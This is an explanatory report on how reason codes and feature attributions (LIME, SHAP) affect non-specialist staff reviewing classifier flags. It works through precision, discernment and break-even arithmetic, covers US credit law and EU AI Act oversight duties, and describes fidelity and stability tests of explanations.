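# Explaining Individual Model Predictions to Non-Specialist Staff: What Reason Codes Do to Decisions and to Trust

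## What reason codes are and why staff are shown them

Many organisations use a classifier, a program trained on past cases to sort new ones, to pick out cases for staff to check. Banks use classifiers on card payments, benefit agencies on claims, and hospitals on patients' records. When the program flags a case, the screen often shows a few reason codes beside the flag. These are short statements of the main factors that led the program to flag that case, such as "declared income differs from employer's record" or "second change of address this year".

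Most people who read these codes are fraud analysts, nurses, caseworkers and other staff who know the work but have no training in machine learning. An organisation that gives them reasons usually hopes they will use their knowledge to catch the flags that are wrong. But a list of plausible factors may also make any flag look well founded, and staff may then accept more flags, both right and wrong.

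### From score to decision

In an invented example, an agency's classifier uses some twenty facts from a benefit claim to give it a score of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agency sends every claim that scores 0.50 or more to a caseworker, who sees the score with two reason codes underneath. She can accept the flag and stop the payment, override it and let the payment go out, escalate the claim to a senior colleague or a fraud team, or investigate by ringing the employer or asking for payslips before deciding. An experiment that only lets participants accept or reject the flag leaves out investigation, where a reason code may be especially useful because it can show the caseworker what to check first.

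The threshold of 0.50 is the agency's choice. A lower one would catch more of the faulty claims and would also send more sound ones to the queue. Suppose that the agency handles 10,000 claims, that 1,000 of them contain a fault (fraud or an honest mistake), and that the threshold divides them like this:

| | Faulty claims | Sound claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 520 | 8,680 | 9,200 |
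| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all claims that have a fault, here 10%. Flag precision is the share of flags that are right, 480 of 800, or 60%. Recall is the share of faulty claims that the classifier flags, 480 of 1,000, or 48%. The other 520 never reach a caseworker, so explaining flags cannot help caseworkers find them. The false positive rate is the share of sound claims that the classifier flags by mistake, 320 of 9,000, or 3.6%. It is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, which in this agency is 320 of 800, or 40%.

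Flag precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, were used at an agency where only 1% of claims have a fault, it would flag 48 faulty claims and 352 sound ones out of 10,000, and precision would drop to 12%. A caseworker there who accepted most flags would be wrong most of the time.

Overreliance means accepting the classifier's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Caseworkers at the first agency, seeing only scores, might accept 360 of the 480 right flags (75%) and 80 of the 320 wrong ones (25%). The difference between those two rates, 50 percentage points, is their discernment. If the agency then adds reason codes and the caseworkers accept 432 right flags (90%) and 128 wrong ones (40%), underreliance falls from 25% to 10%, overreliance rises from 25% to 40%, and discernment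 stays at 50 points. Managers would see fewer overrides, and a staff survey might well find more confidence in the system, but the caseworkers would be no better at telling right flags from wrong ones.

### How a system arrives at its reasons

A credit scorecard is the simplest case. It awards points for each factor, such as years at the current address or number of recent loan applications, and adds them up. A lender can find where an applicant lost points by comparing the points for each factor with an average. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) on its rules for notices to rejected applicants, permits using the average for all applicants or the average for those whose total was at or just above the pass mark. The choice can change which factor ranks first, though both rankings describe the scorecard correctly. Suppose an applicant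 gets 12 points for length of residence and 8 for recent loan applications. If all applicants average 20 and 14, residence is the bigger loss, 8 points against 6. If the applicants who only just passed average 15 and 13, recent loan applications are the bigger loss, 5 points against 3.

More complex models have no column of points from which to read the reasons for a score. For these, software computes a post-hoc explanation, one worked out after the fact for a model that people can't read directly. This is usually a feature attribution, which gives each input a number measuring how much it raised or lowered this score. The system then turns the largest numbers into reason codes.

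Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely known method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which does not use the classifier's internal workings. To explain how a document was classified, the software makes many copies with random words missing, 5,000 in one of the paper's examples, and runs each copy through the classifier. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily and limiting how many words the model may use. The linear model's weights are the explanation. This model only has to match the classifier on cases similar to this one, so a factor that matters here may matter little for the classifier as a whole. Because the copies are random, a second run can also give somewhat different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to that noise,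 but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases its method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the factors are the players, and the payout is the gap between this case's score and the average score. The software starts from the average, adds the facts of the case one at a time, and records how much each one moves the score. Because the order can affect the result, the software averages over every possible order.

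Take the benefit claim again, and assume that only two of its facts move the score: A, the second change of address, and B, the mismatch between declared income and the employer's record. The average score is 0.10. With A alone the score is 0.20, with B alone it is 0.30, and with both it is 0.60. There are two orders in which to bring the facts in:

| Order | Rise due to A | Rise due to B |
|---|---|---|
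| A first, then B | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B first, then A | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A therefore gets 0.20 and B gets 0.30, which together account for the whole rise of 0.50. Alone, A raises the score by 0.10 and B raises it by 0.20, a total of 0.30. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley rule splits it evenly between them. A caseworker who reads "change of address: +0.20" cannot see that half of that figure depends on the income mismatch. If she rings the employer and finds that the mismatch was a typing error, the change of address adds only 0.10.

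Lundberg and Lee justify this rule by proving that, among explanations that give each factor one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions on how the explanation fits the model. The numbers must sum to the model's output. A factor that is absent from the case must get zero. And if the model changes so that a factor contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other factors, its number must not fall.

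The full calculation needs a score for every combination of factors. Two factors make four combinations, and twenty make more than a million, so practical versions estimate the values from a sample of combinations. A common shortcut also treats the factors as independent, but in a benefit file rent goes with household size and age with work history, so the software may average over implausible claimants. For a linear model, the same shortcut gives the factor's weight times this case's value minus the average value, with the subtraction done first. On a scorecard, that is the applicant's points for the factor minus the average points of all applicants, which is one of the CFPB's two methods. In this sense, SHAP extends an old lending practice to models that don't assign points.

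Some explanations are counterfactuals rather than lists of weighted factors. A counterfactual describes a change to the case that would have led to a different output. Suppose that setting a factor to an ordinary value has the same effect as leaving it out. Then "if the incomes had matched, the score would have been 0.20 and nobody would have flagged the claim" is a true counterfactual for the example, and so is "with no change of address, the score would have been 0.30". Whoever designs the screen has to choose which one the caseworker sees.

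Another approach is to show staff similar past cases and their outcomes, such as five earlier claims that resemble this one, four of which proved faulty. The caseworker can judge these cases for herself, but their similarity depends on a distance measure that someone chose, and the classifier may not have used that similarity at all. More recently, developers have had language models write a rationale in ordinary prose. The language model may work from the attributions, or from only the case file and the score. Either way, the rationale is a second model's account of the first, and its faithfulness to what the classifier computed needs separate testing, as with every post-hoc method.

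### What the caseworker can do with them

The classifier has learned that past claims with an income mismatch more often turned out faulty. That pattern might come from fraud, from employers who file their records late, or from an agency that used to investigate mismatches more than anything else and so found more faults there. The caseworker therefore cannot tell from the figures 0.20 and 0.30 whether an income mismatch causes fraud.

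The caseworker also can't tell from the reason codes whether the score is right. The attributions account for the 0.60 by construction, even if the claimant is entirely honest. Two claimants with identical facts on file get the same score and the same reasons, even if one is lying and the other is the victim of a payroll error. To tell them apart, the caseworker needs information from outside the model, such as a payslip, a phone call, or her own memory of how a certain employer files its returns.

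Ribeiro and colleagues based their case for explanations on this kind of outside knowledge. In their illustration, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction while "no fatigue" counted against it. She can compare that list with what she knows of medicine and accept or reject the prediction. In another example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. The explanation of a single post showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Anyone who reads English can see that these words come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

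In that example, a reason exposed a bad model, and the remedy was for developers to repair the data and retrain, which a caseworker can't do. She has one claim in front of her, and the factors behind a wrong flag will often be sensible ones, like an income mismatch, that would also appear behind a correct flag. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably in use. They also described explanations as a way to get people to trust and use machine learning, provided the explanations are faithful and intelligible, and cited earlier findings that explanations made people more willing to accept film recommendations. Greater acceptance is a reasonable goal for film recommendations, but a caseworker's job is to find the wrong flags, so greater acceptance is good only when the flags she accepts are correct.

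### Credit law: reasons for the applicant

The short list of reasons has a legal model that predates all of these methods. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. Authority over those rules passed from the Federal Reserve to the CFPB in July 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, according to the bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). A lender that turns down an application must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons, or at least tell her that she has the right to receive them. Telling her that she fell short of the qualifying score is not enough, according to a passage of the regulation quoted in a post in the bankers' forum thread *Reg B adverse action*.

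The commentary on Regulation B contains several rules that designers of staff screens would recognise. The lender must give reasons that it actually considered or scored, and may not leave out any principal reason. It must disclose the real factor even if that factor's link to creditworthiness is unclear; the CFPB's example is "age of automobile". It need not explain how or why the factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. Ticking the nearest item on a standard form is also not enough. In the Federal Reserve's version of the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender that looks only at bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

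A rule also covers decisions that combine a score with human judgement. If the applicant failed at the scoring stage, the reasons come from the score. If she passed it and an employee then refused her, they come from what the employee reviewed. If the score fell in a grey band and an employee made the final decision, they come from both.

Applicants and caseworkers, however, need different things from a reason. An applicant who reads "length of residence" can correct a wrong record, complain, or wait a year and apply again. She does not have to estimate how likely the score is to be right, as a caseworker does. Because the notice justifies a refusal, it lists only factors that counted against her. A staff screen modelled on a credit notice therefore leaves out evidence against the flag, which a reviewer would want when deciding whether to override it. LIME's flu display included such evidence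 by listing "no fatigue", which counted against the model's prediction.

The CFPB published two circulars on how these duties apply to newer models. Circular 2022-03 dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Circular 2023-03 addressed whether lenders that use artificial intelligence may rely on the checklist in the sample forms when the listed reasons do not accurately identify the real ones. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. But CustomsMobile's copy of the CFPB version of Regulation B, last checked for updates on 24 August 2026, still has the sample forms and the wording on "length of residence". Lexaris's copy of the regulation defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant", which reads broadly enough to include a neural network. On that wording,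 a lender with a complex model still owes specific and accurate reasons, though it no longer has the bureau's guidance on how to produce them. The law firm Venable cautioned in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) that other regulators, plaintiffs and courts may have adopted positions from withdrawn guidance, so those positions can outlast it.

### The EU AI Act: duties towards overseers and towards those affected

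European law does address the person who reviews the flag. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what their human overseers must be able to do. The company that develops the system, called the provider, must supply it in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits and watch for malfunctions. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation, and to stop the system. The Act also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output.

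Article 13 adds that a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. They must also cover, "where applicable", the system's technical capability to provide information that helps explain its output. Neither article requires a reason code for every flag. A provider could offer reason codes as one way to help overseers interpret output, but if the codes made staff accept wrong flags more often, they would work against the duty about automation bias.

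An agency still has these duties when a caseworker is involved in the decision. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes access to essential services, and a system that screens benefit claims would most naturally fall there. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a preparatory task, and providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify. The Commission expects to finish the guidelines by the end of 2026.

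Articles 13 and 14 are not yet binding. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose preamble cites delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for supervision. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The amending law also softened a duty relevant to staff training. Organisations now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas previously they had to ensure that it was sufficient.

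People who are significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on an Annex III system have a separate right under Article 86. They may ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Critical infrastructure is exempt. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, which is close to the purpose of a US credit notice. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the EU postponed, so on the text it has applied since 2 August 2026, the date also given on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk start in December 2027, so it is unclear whether a benefit claimant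 can invoke the right before then.

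## When an explanation could improve a decision, in theory

A classifier's reasons come from the same case file as its score. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an ideal reviewer would therefore gain nothing from the reasons. If reasons help a real caseworker, it is because she is short of time and doesn't know how the model works. Those same limits can also lead her to misuse the reasons.

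### Why an ideal reviewer would gain nothing

Guo and colleagues measure the value of an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. They set out what the reviewer can do (stop the payment or release it), what may be true (the claim is faulty or sound), and how good or bad each action is in each case. They then imagine a reviewer who knows how often every combination of facts goes with a faulty claim and always takes the action with the best expected result, and who therefore does as well on average as anyone could with the same information.

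Suppose she sorts the agency's past claims into piles, so that all the claims in a pile agree on every fact on file. In one pile, 70% of the claims were faulty, and in another, 15% were. Identical claims get the same score and reasons, so adding the reasons doesn't split any pile. A new claim that belongs in the 70% pile still has a 70% chance of being faulty, and her best action is the same as before. LIME's reasons can vary randomly between identical claims, but this doesn't help her because the variation is unrelated to whether a claim is faulty.

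In symbols, X stands for the facts, Ŷ for the model's output, Z for the explanation, and R for the ideal reviewer's expected payoff. The result is

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof uses the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that a signal derived from another is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision.

By the same argument, the ideal reviewer doesn't need the score either, since she already knows the 70%. Agencies use classifiers because real caseworkers don't know such figures, and reasons may likewise help them with something they can't do unaided. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether reasons help in practice. It does show that reasons contain no evidence about the claimant beyond what is in the file. But the proof assumes that the reviewer can see every fact the classifier used. If the employer's record sits in a tax database that the caseworker can't open,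 "declared income differs from employer's record" gives her new information.

Guo and colleagues recommend estimating how much decisions could improve before running any trial with staff. In their example, which uses hospital records and chest X-rays, an ideal reviewer with the patient's data scored about 0.12 higher than one who knew only how common the disease was, an improvement of roughly 25%. An ideal reviewer given only LIME or SHAP output, or only a similar past case, would have gained much less. Most of the possible improvement came from reading the patient's data well, and an explanation could at best make that easier.

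They also ask whether an explanation contains anything that people's own judgements don't already reflect. In an earlier experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost nothing to what readers could already see, and showing them changed accuracy by at most two percentage points in either direction. An experienced fraud analyst may get equally little from a code that names the first thing she would have looked at.

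### How reasons can help a real reviewer

An explanation can help most directly by letting the reviewer check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they allow this check. Its main example is a program that says whether a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze herself or trust the program. If the program draws its path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to computer science problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to find but are quick to check. A path that runs through a wall doesn't show that the maze has no exit, so the check can only confirm that there is one. How much a path helps also depends on the question. If the program has to say which of three exits is nearest, they expect a single path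 to help little and the shortest path to each exit to help much more.

Reason codes seldom let staff check an answer the way the drawn path does. A caseworker can confirm that the two incomes differ, but many valid claims also have an income mismatch. According to Fok and Weld, feature attributions in general describe how a model reached its output but rarely let anyone verify that the output is right. Sometimes an attribution does reveal a fatal flaw, as when a program diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. This is rare, because a wrong output can come with a credible reason. The stated reason can also be bad when the output is correct, and a reviewer who notices this may then reject a correct answer.

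Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations let people check the program's answer in five of the tasks, and in all five the person and program together did better than either did alone. The pair did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did so when people saw just the program's answer and its confidence. This fits the theory well, though Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, when the studies' results were already public. The five successes also came from mazes, trivia and other questions whose answers someone could confirm on the spot, whereas judging whether a claimant is honest often requires facts that aren't on the screen.

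Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can be useful without being checkable. A general warning that a model is unreliable doesn't verify any single output, but it can prompt people to rely more on their own knowledge. This objection is sound, but ordinary reason codes contain no such warning, so Fok and Weld's doubts still apply to them.

A reason code that can't settle whether a prediction is right may still make the prediction easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose between doing a task themselves, checking a program's output and simply accepting it, weighing the effort of each against the benefit of being right. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, explanations should not change overreliance. If the task is hard and the explanation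 is easy to check, overreliance should fall, and the paper's maze experiments supported this.

A reason code might save a caseworker a lot of time. Suppose a full review takes 40 minutes and her targets allow her ten. If the code is "Declared income differs from employer's record", she can make a five-minute phone call and get evidence that the code itself does not supply. A code such as "Length of residence" would not tell her whom to call. A code that directs her attention will probably also make her look less closely at facts it leaves out, including any that favour the claimant.

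Reasons can also show that the model lacks a fact the reviewer knows. A caseworker may remember that a certain employer always files its returns a month late. A score alone doesn't tell her whether that matters, but if she sees that the flag rests largely on the income mismatch, she has good grounds for doubting it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) explain in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* why such knowledge is necessary in general. They distinguish what is true of the cases, what the model outputs, and where the two differ. An explanation derives from the model, so by itself it can teach people only about the model. To identify the model's errors, they also need knowledge of the task from another source. Domain staff have more of that knowledge than most lay participants in experiments, which is one reason to expect them to benefit more from reason codes.

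An organisation can test whether its staff have such private knowledge. Guo and colleagues suggest taking decisions that staff made without explanations and asking whether an ideal reasoner could predict outcomes better from those decisions plus the model's inputs than from the inputs alone. If so, staff have information that the model lacks. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) makes a related proposal to change the explanation itself, using a variant of SHAP designed to explain what a signal reveals about the real outcome as well as the model's prediction. In an experiment, this variant improved decisions more than an existing method did, but its developers have not yet tested it in working organisations where staff have private knowledge.

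### How reasons can mislead

Because the score already takes the listed factors into account, a caseworker who treats them as further evidence counts the same facts twice. Suppose that 60% of claims with a score of 0.60 are faulty, so the odds of a fault are 1.5 to 1. She reads that the incomes differ, recalls that mismatches are three times as common among faulty claims as among sound ones, and triples the odds to 4.5 to 1. She is now 82% sure of a fault, when the right figure is still 60%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) includes misreading and overweighting a model's output among the reasons people get less from it than an ideal reasoner would.

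She may also mistake a factor for a cause, though the model has learned only which facts tend to occur with faulty claims. If the code reads "second change of address this year", she might assume that the claimant moved to hide a partner's income, and start looking for facts that support this.

Fok and Weld warn that reasons matching a reviewer's expectations can feed confirmation bias, and that she may explain away reasons that don't match. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, people were more likely to agree with a model when its explanation fitted their intuitions. Relying on whether reasons look sensible is useful only if right flags have sensible-looking reasons more often than wrong ones do. Suppose a caseworker accepts every flag whose reasons look sensible and rejects the rest. If 90% of right flags and 85% of wrong ones have sensible-looking reasons, her discernment is 5 percentage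 points.

Some people may also think a system is competent just because it gives reasons. Researchers have tested this by showing participants empty explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system used its explanations somewhat more often in their decisions (a correlation of 0.26). Those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the system less. These correlations don't show that the explanations produced the trust, because people who already trust a system may be more inclined to read its explanations.

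### Measuring discernment

Discernment is the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong flags. It is 100 percentage points for staff who accept every right flag and no wrong ones, and zero for staff who accept both kinds equally often. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a similar definition of appropriate reliance, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything an accurate system recommends gets good results but doesn't meet that definition.

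Medical statisticians call this quantity Youden's J and use it to judge diagnostic tests. It equals sensitivity (the share of ill people who test positive) plus specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) minus one. Here the caseworker's decision corresponds to the test, and a flag being right corresponds to the illness.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use a related method, signal detection theory, to separate people's ability to tell right advice from wrong from their general readiness to accept advice. The method converts each acceptance rate into a position on a bell curve, z. Ability, written d′, is z for right advice minus z for wrong advice. The measure of readiness, c, is minus the average of the two z values, so it falls as people accept more. Suppose reason codes raise acceptance of right flags from 70% to 80% and of wrong flags from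 40% to 50%. Discernment, the gap between the two rates, stays at 30 points, while d′ rises from 0.78 to 0.84 and c falls from −0.14 to −0.42. On either measure, nearly all of the change is greater readiness to accept. The small rise in d′ comes from the bell-curve scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

Berger and colleagues applied this method to 16 sets of results in which people saw explanations and found no clear overall pattern in either ability or readiness. Their data also show that people can be too reluctant to accept advice. Across ten datasets without explanations, people whose own judgement conflicted with the advice adopted it 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong, a discernment of 14 points. Since the advice was right in 77% of all cases, more acceptance would often have helped. A caseworker who sees the flag before forming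 a view has no earlier judgement to defend, so she may be less resistant.

Fok and Weld object to grading each acceptance by how the case turned out. If two identical loan applications get the same advice and only one borrower repays, relying on the advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They would instead judge whether a person relies on the program when it is likely to do better than she would. The objection applies less to discernment because it is a rate over many cases. But if the available facts don't determine the outcome, no reviewer can reach 100 points, and a low figure may reflect hard cases as much as poor judgement. Comparing staff with and without reasons is therefore fair only if both groups handle similar flags.

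Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal reasoner who must follow the program as often as they do. If people do worse than this reasoner, the loss comes from following the program in the wrong cases. If the reasoner would do better without that restriction, the further loss comes from following the program too often or too rarely. Reason codes that only make staff more willing to accept flags can reduce or increase this second loss.

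### The break-even precision

Accepting flags more readily can be good or bad, depending on what share of them are right. The table applies the acceptance rates above to 100 flags at each of two agencies, one where 20% of flags are right and one where 80% are.

| | 20 right, 80 wrong | 80 right, 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Without reasons** | | |
| Right flags accepted (70%) | 14 | 56 |
| Wrong flags rejected (60%) | 48 | 12 |
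| Correct decisions | 62 | 68 |
| **With reasons** | | |
| Right flags accepted (80%) | 16 | 64 |
| Wrong flags rejected (50%) | 40 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 56 | 74 |

The same reason codes, with the same effect on staff, cost one agency six correct decisions and gain the other six.

To get the general rule, let p be flag precision, a the acceptance rate for right flags and b the acceptance rate for wrong ones. The share of correct decisions is

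p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

If reasons raise a by r and b by w, the share changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × w

The change in correct decisions is zero at the break-even precision, p = w / (r + w). If reasons raise acceptance of both right and wrong flags, they increase correct decisions when precision is above break-even and reduce them when it is below. Break-even is 50% if the two rises are equal, as in the table, and 67% if acceptance of wrong flags rises twice as much as acceptance of right ones. Reasons that raise acceptance of right flags and lower acceptance of wrong ones help at any precision.

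The benefit agency from the earlier example had 800 flags and a precision of 60%, and its reason codes raised the acceptance rates for right and wrong flags by 15 points each. Its caseworkers would accept 72 more right flags and 48 more wrong ones, a net gain of 24 correct decisions. At the agency with the lower base rate, which had 400 flags and a precision of 12%, the same increases would mean accepting about 7 more right flags and 53 more wrong ones, a net loss of about 46 correct decisions. This assumes that staff react the same way at both agencies, but caseworkers who learn that most flags are wrong may well become harder to persuade.

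Results from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrate the rule. Natural-language explanations raised acceptance of correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Taken at face value, a gain of 4.7 percentage points and a loss of 2.3 put the AI's break-even accuracy at 33%. But the loss was not statistically significant, and the margin of error allows for a loss of about 8 points, which would raise break-even above 60%. The researchers caution against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

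When staff accept more recommendations, their results also move closer to those of the classifier alone. People who follow every recommendation are exactly as accurate as the AI (*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 2022). In the table, accepting every flag would give 80 correct decisions at the high-precision agency, more than staff achieve with or without reasons. At the other agency, accepting every flag would give 20 correct decisions and rejecting every flag would give 80. Researchers testing a very accurate program can therefore report that explanations improved decisions when the explanations only made people more compliant. Fok and Weld raise this doubt about a group of studies in which the program was much better than the participants.

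To use the rule, an agency has to know its flag precision, which it can't estimate from caseworkers' decisions alone. If a caseworker accepts a wrong flag and nobody looks further, the flag will appear correct in the records. Investigating a random sample of flags more fully would give a more reliable estimate.

### When one error costs more than the other

So far the two errors have counted equally, but stopping an honest claimant's payment may do more harm than letting a faulty claim through. If M is the cost of missing a right flag and S the cost of accepting a wrong one, the net benefit per flag becomes

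p × M × r − (1 − p) × S × w

and the break-even precision becomes S × w / (M × r + S × w).

Suppose the agency considers a wrongly stopped payment three times as bad as a missed fault. If reason codes raise acceptance of right and wrong flags equally, the break-even precision rises from 50% to 75%. At the agency with 60% precision, the 72 extra right flags accepted then prevent 72 units of harm and the 48 extra wrong ones cause 144, so the reason codes do harm overall even though they increase the number of correct decisions. A hospital might instead consider missing a patient who is getting worse nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit to the bedside. Break-even then falls to 10%, and reasons that make nurses readier to respond could help even if the alerts are fairly imprecise.

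Judging reason codes by discernment alone implicitly weights missed right flags against accepted wrong ones. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that Youden's J gives the two errors equal weight only when half the cases are positive. In the table, at 20% precision, reasons lead staff to accept 2 more right flags and 8 more wrong ones. Discernment doesn't change, so it treats missing one right flag as equal to accepting four wrong ones. At 80% precision the figures are 8 and 2, and the implied ratio reverses. Smits thinks people's views of the two errors are unlikely to change in this way between populations, and recommends stating the cost ratio openly.

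An organisation weighs missed cases against false alarms even if it never states the ratio it uses. *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* makes this point about medical tests and suggests checking whether the implied ratio is absurd. Statistics can't supply the right ratio, and *From blue November to broader diagnosis* leaves clinicians to decide which diagnostic error matters more. At a benefit agency, managers would have to decide how many missed faults they would tolerate to avoid stopping one honest claimant's payment.

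## How the quality of an explanation is tested

An agency has to watch what its staff do with right and wrong flags to measure discernment, which takes a lot of staff time. Most tests of explanations take less time and measure something else. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the tests into three levels. "Functionally-grounded" tests involve no people and grade an explanation by a formula. "Human-grounded" tests give people, often lay volunteers, a simplified task. "Application-grounded" tests have real users do the real job, such as doctors diagnosing patients, and measure whether explanations help them do it better.

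Doshi-Velez and Kim consider tests without people, which score explanations by a formula, most useful once experiments with people have shown that the formula picks out explanations people can use. They listed the question of which formulas suit which jobs as an open problem. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help caseworkers, unless someone has tested whether the formula picks out explanations caseworkers can use.

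### Removing a factor to see whether the score moves

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. A common test changes the factors that the explanation ranks highest and runs the case through the model again. In the benefit claim from the earlier example, the score was 0.60, and SHAP credited the income mismatch with 0.30 and the second change of address with 0.20. A tester would proceed like this:

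1. Give the top-ranked factor an ordinary value, so that the two incomes match, and record the new score. It falls to 0.20.
2. Restore that factor and do the same to one that the explanation ranks low, such as household size. The score stays at 0.60.
3. Repeat this for many claims and compare the average fall for top-ranked factors with the average fall for low-ranked or randomly chosen ones.

If the two averages are close, the ranking doesn't match the model. The test is better at checking the order of the factors than the size of their numbers. In this example, removing the mismatch lowered the score by 0.40, although its SHAP value was only 0.30. Removing the change of address alone would lower the score by 0.30, although its SHAP value is 0.20. The drops are larger because removing either factor eliminates their whole joint effect, which SHAP splits between them, so the difference is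 not an error in the SHAP values.

Removing a factor can also produce claims that are unlikely to exist. If the tester sets the rent to an average value but leaves the household size at seven, the training data probably included no such claim, and the model's score may mean little. One alternative, Remove and Retrain, trains the model again with and without the top-ranked factors. This requires access to the model, but Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that people often use post-hoc explanations without such access, as when an agency buys its classifier from a supplier. The retrained model may also make up for a missing factor by using a related one, such as late filing in place of the income mismatch. The test would then understate how much the original model relied on the mismatch.

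The comparison in the second step matters as much as the removal. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) audited explanations for alerts about workers who misuse their access, such as by copying confidential files before leaving their jobs. The detectors are mostly language models trained on logs of ordinary working days. They score each new day by how badly they predict its log, and an analyst reviews the most unusual days. The explanations name patterns of activity inside the model, called features, that are stronger on days of misuse.

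In the main detector, removing five such features hurt the model's predictions of what workers did on days of misuse more than a control edit did, so the model was using them. But relative to the same control, the removal did more damage on matched ordinary days than on days of misuse, so the features were not specific to misuse. A reason code can have the same weakness if it names a factor that affects every claimant's score, because that factor explains little about why this claim stood out.

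Angdembay then examined the control. A good control changes the model about as much as removing the features does but leaves them in place, so the tester has to choose how to measure the size of a change. One standard measure counts a change in every neuron equally, and another scales each change by that neuron's typical size. In 33 of 34 runs on seven language models, shifting the measure by at most 18% of the distance between these two cut the difference between removal and control by at least 58%, or reversed it. The shift had to be in a particular direction. Random shifts of the same size mostly left the difference intact, so a tester who tried only those would have called the result robust. Angdembay recommends choosing the measure before seeing any results and reporting how small a change to it would overturn them.

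The choice of comparison group also affected the explanation, as it does on a credit scorecard. In an exploratory analysis, Angdembay found that using a different comparison group of workers changed many of the features named in the explanation. Much of the audit's data came from simulated workplaces, and the effects in several of the trained detectors were too small to measure. The audit included no analysts, so it provides no evidence on whether better-tested explanations would improve their decisions.

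### Repeating the explanation and comparing methods

A stability test checks whether the reasons stay the same when nothing important has changed. The tester can generate an explanation for the same claim ten times, change the rent by a pound and generate it again, or retrain the classifier on a fresh sample of past claims. Suppose the income mismatch comes first all ten times, but the second code is the change of address six times and late filing four times. The second code the caseworker reads then depends on chance, which may also affect whom she rings.

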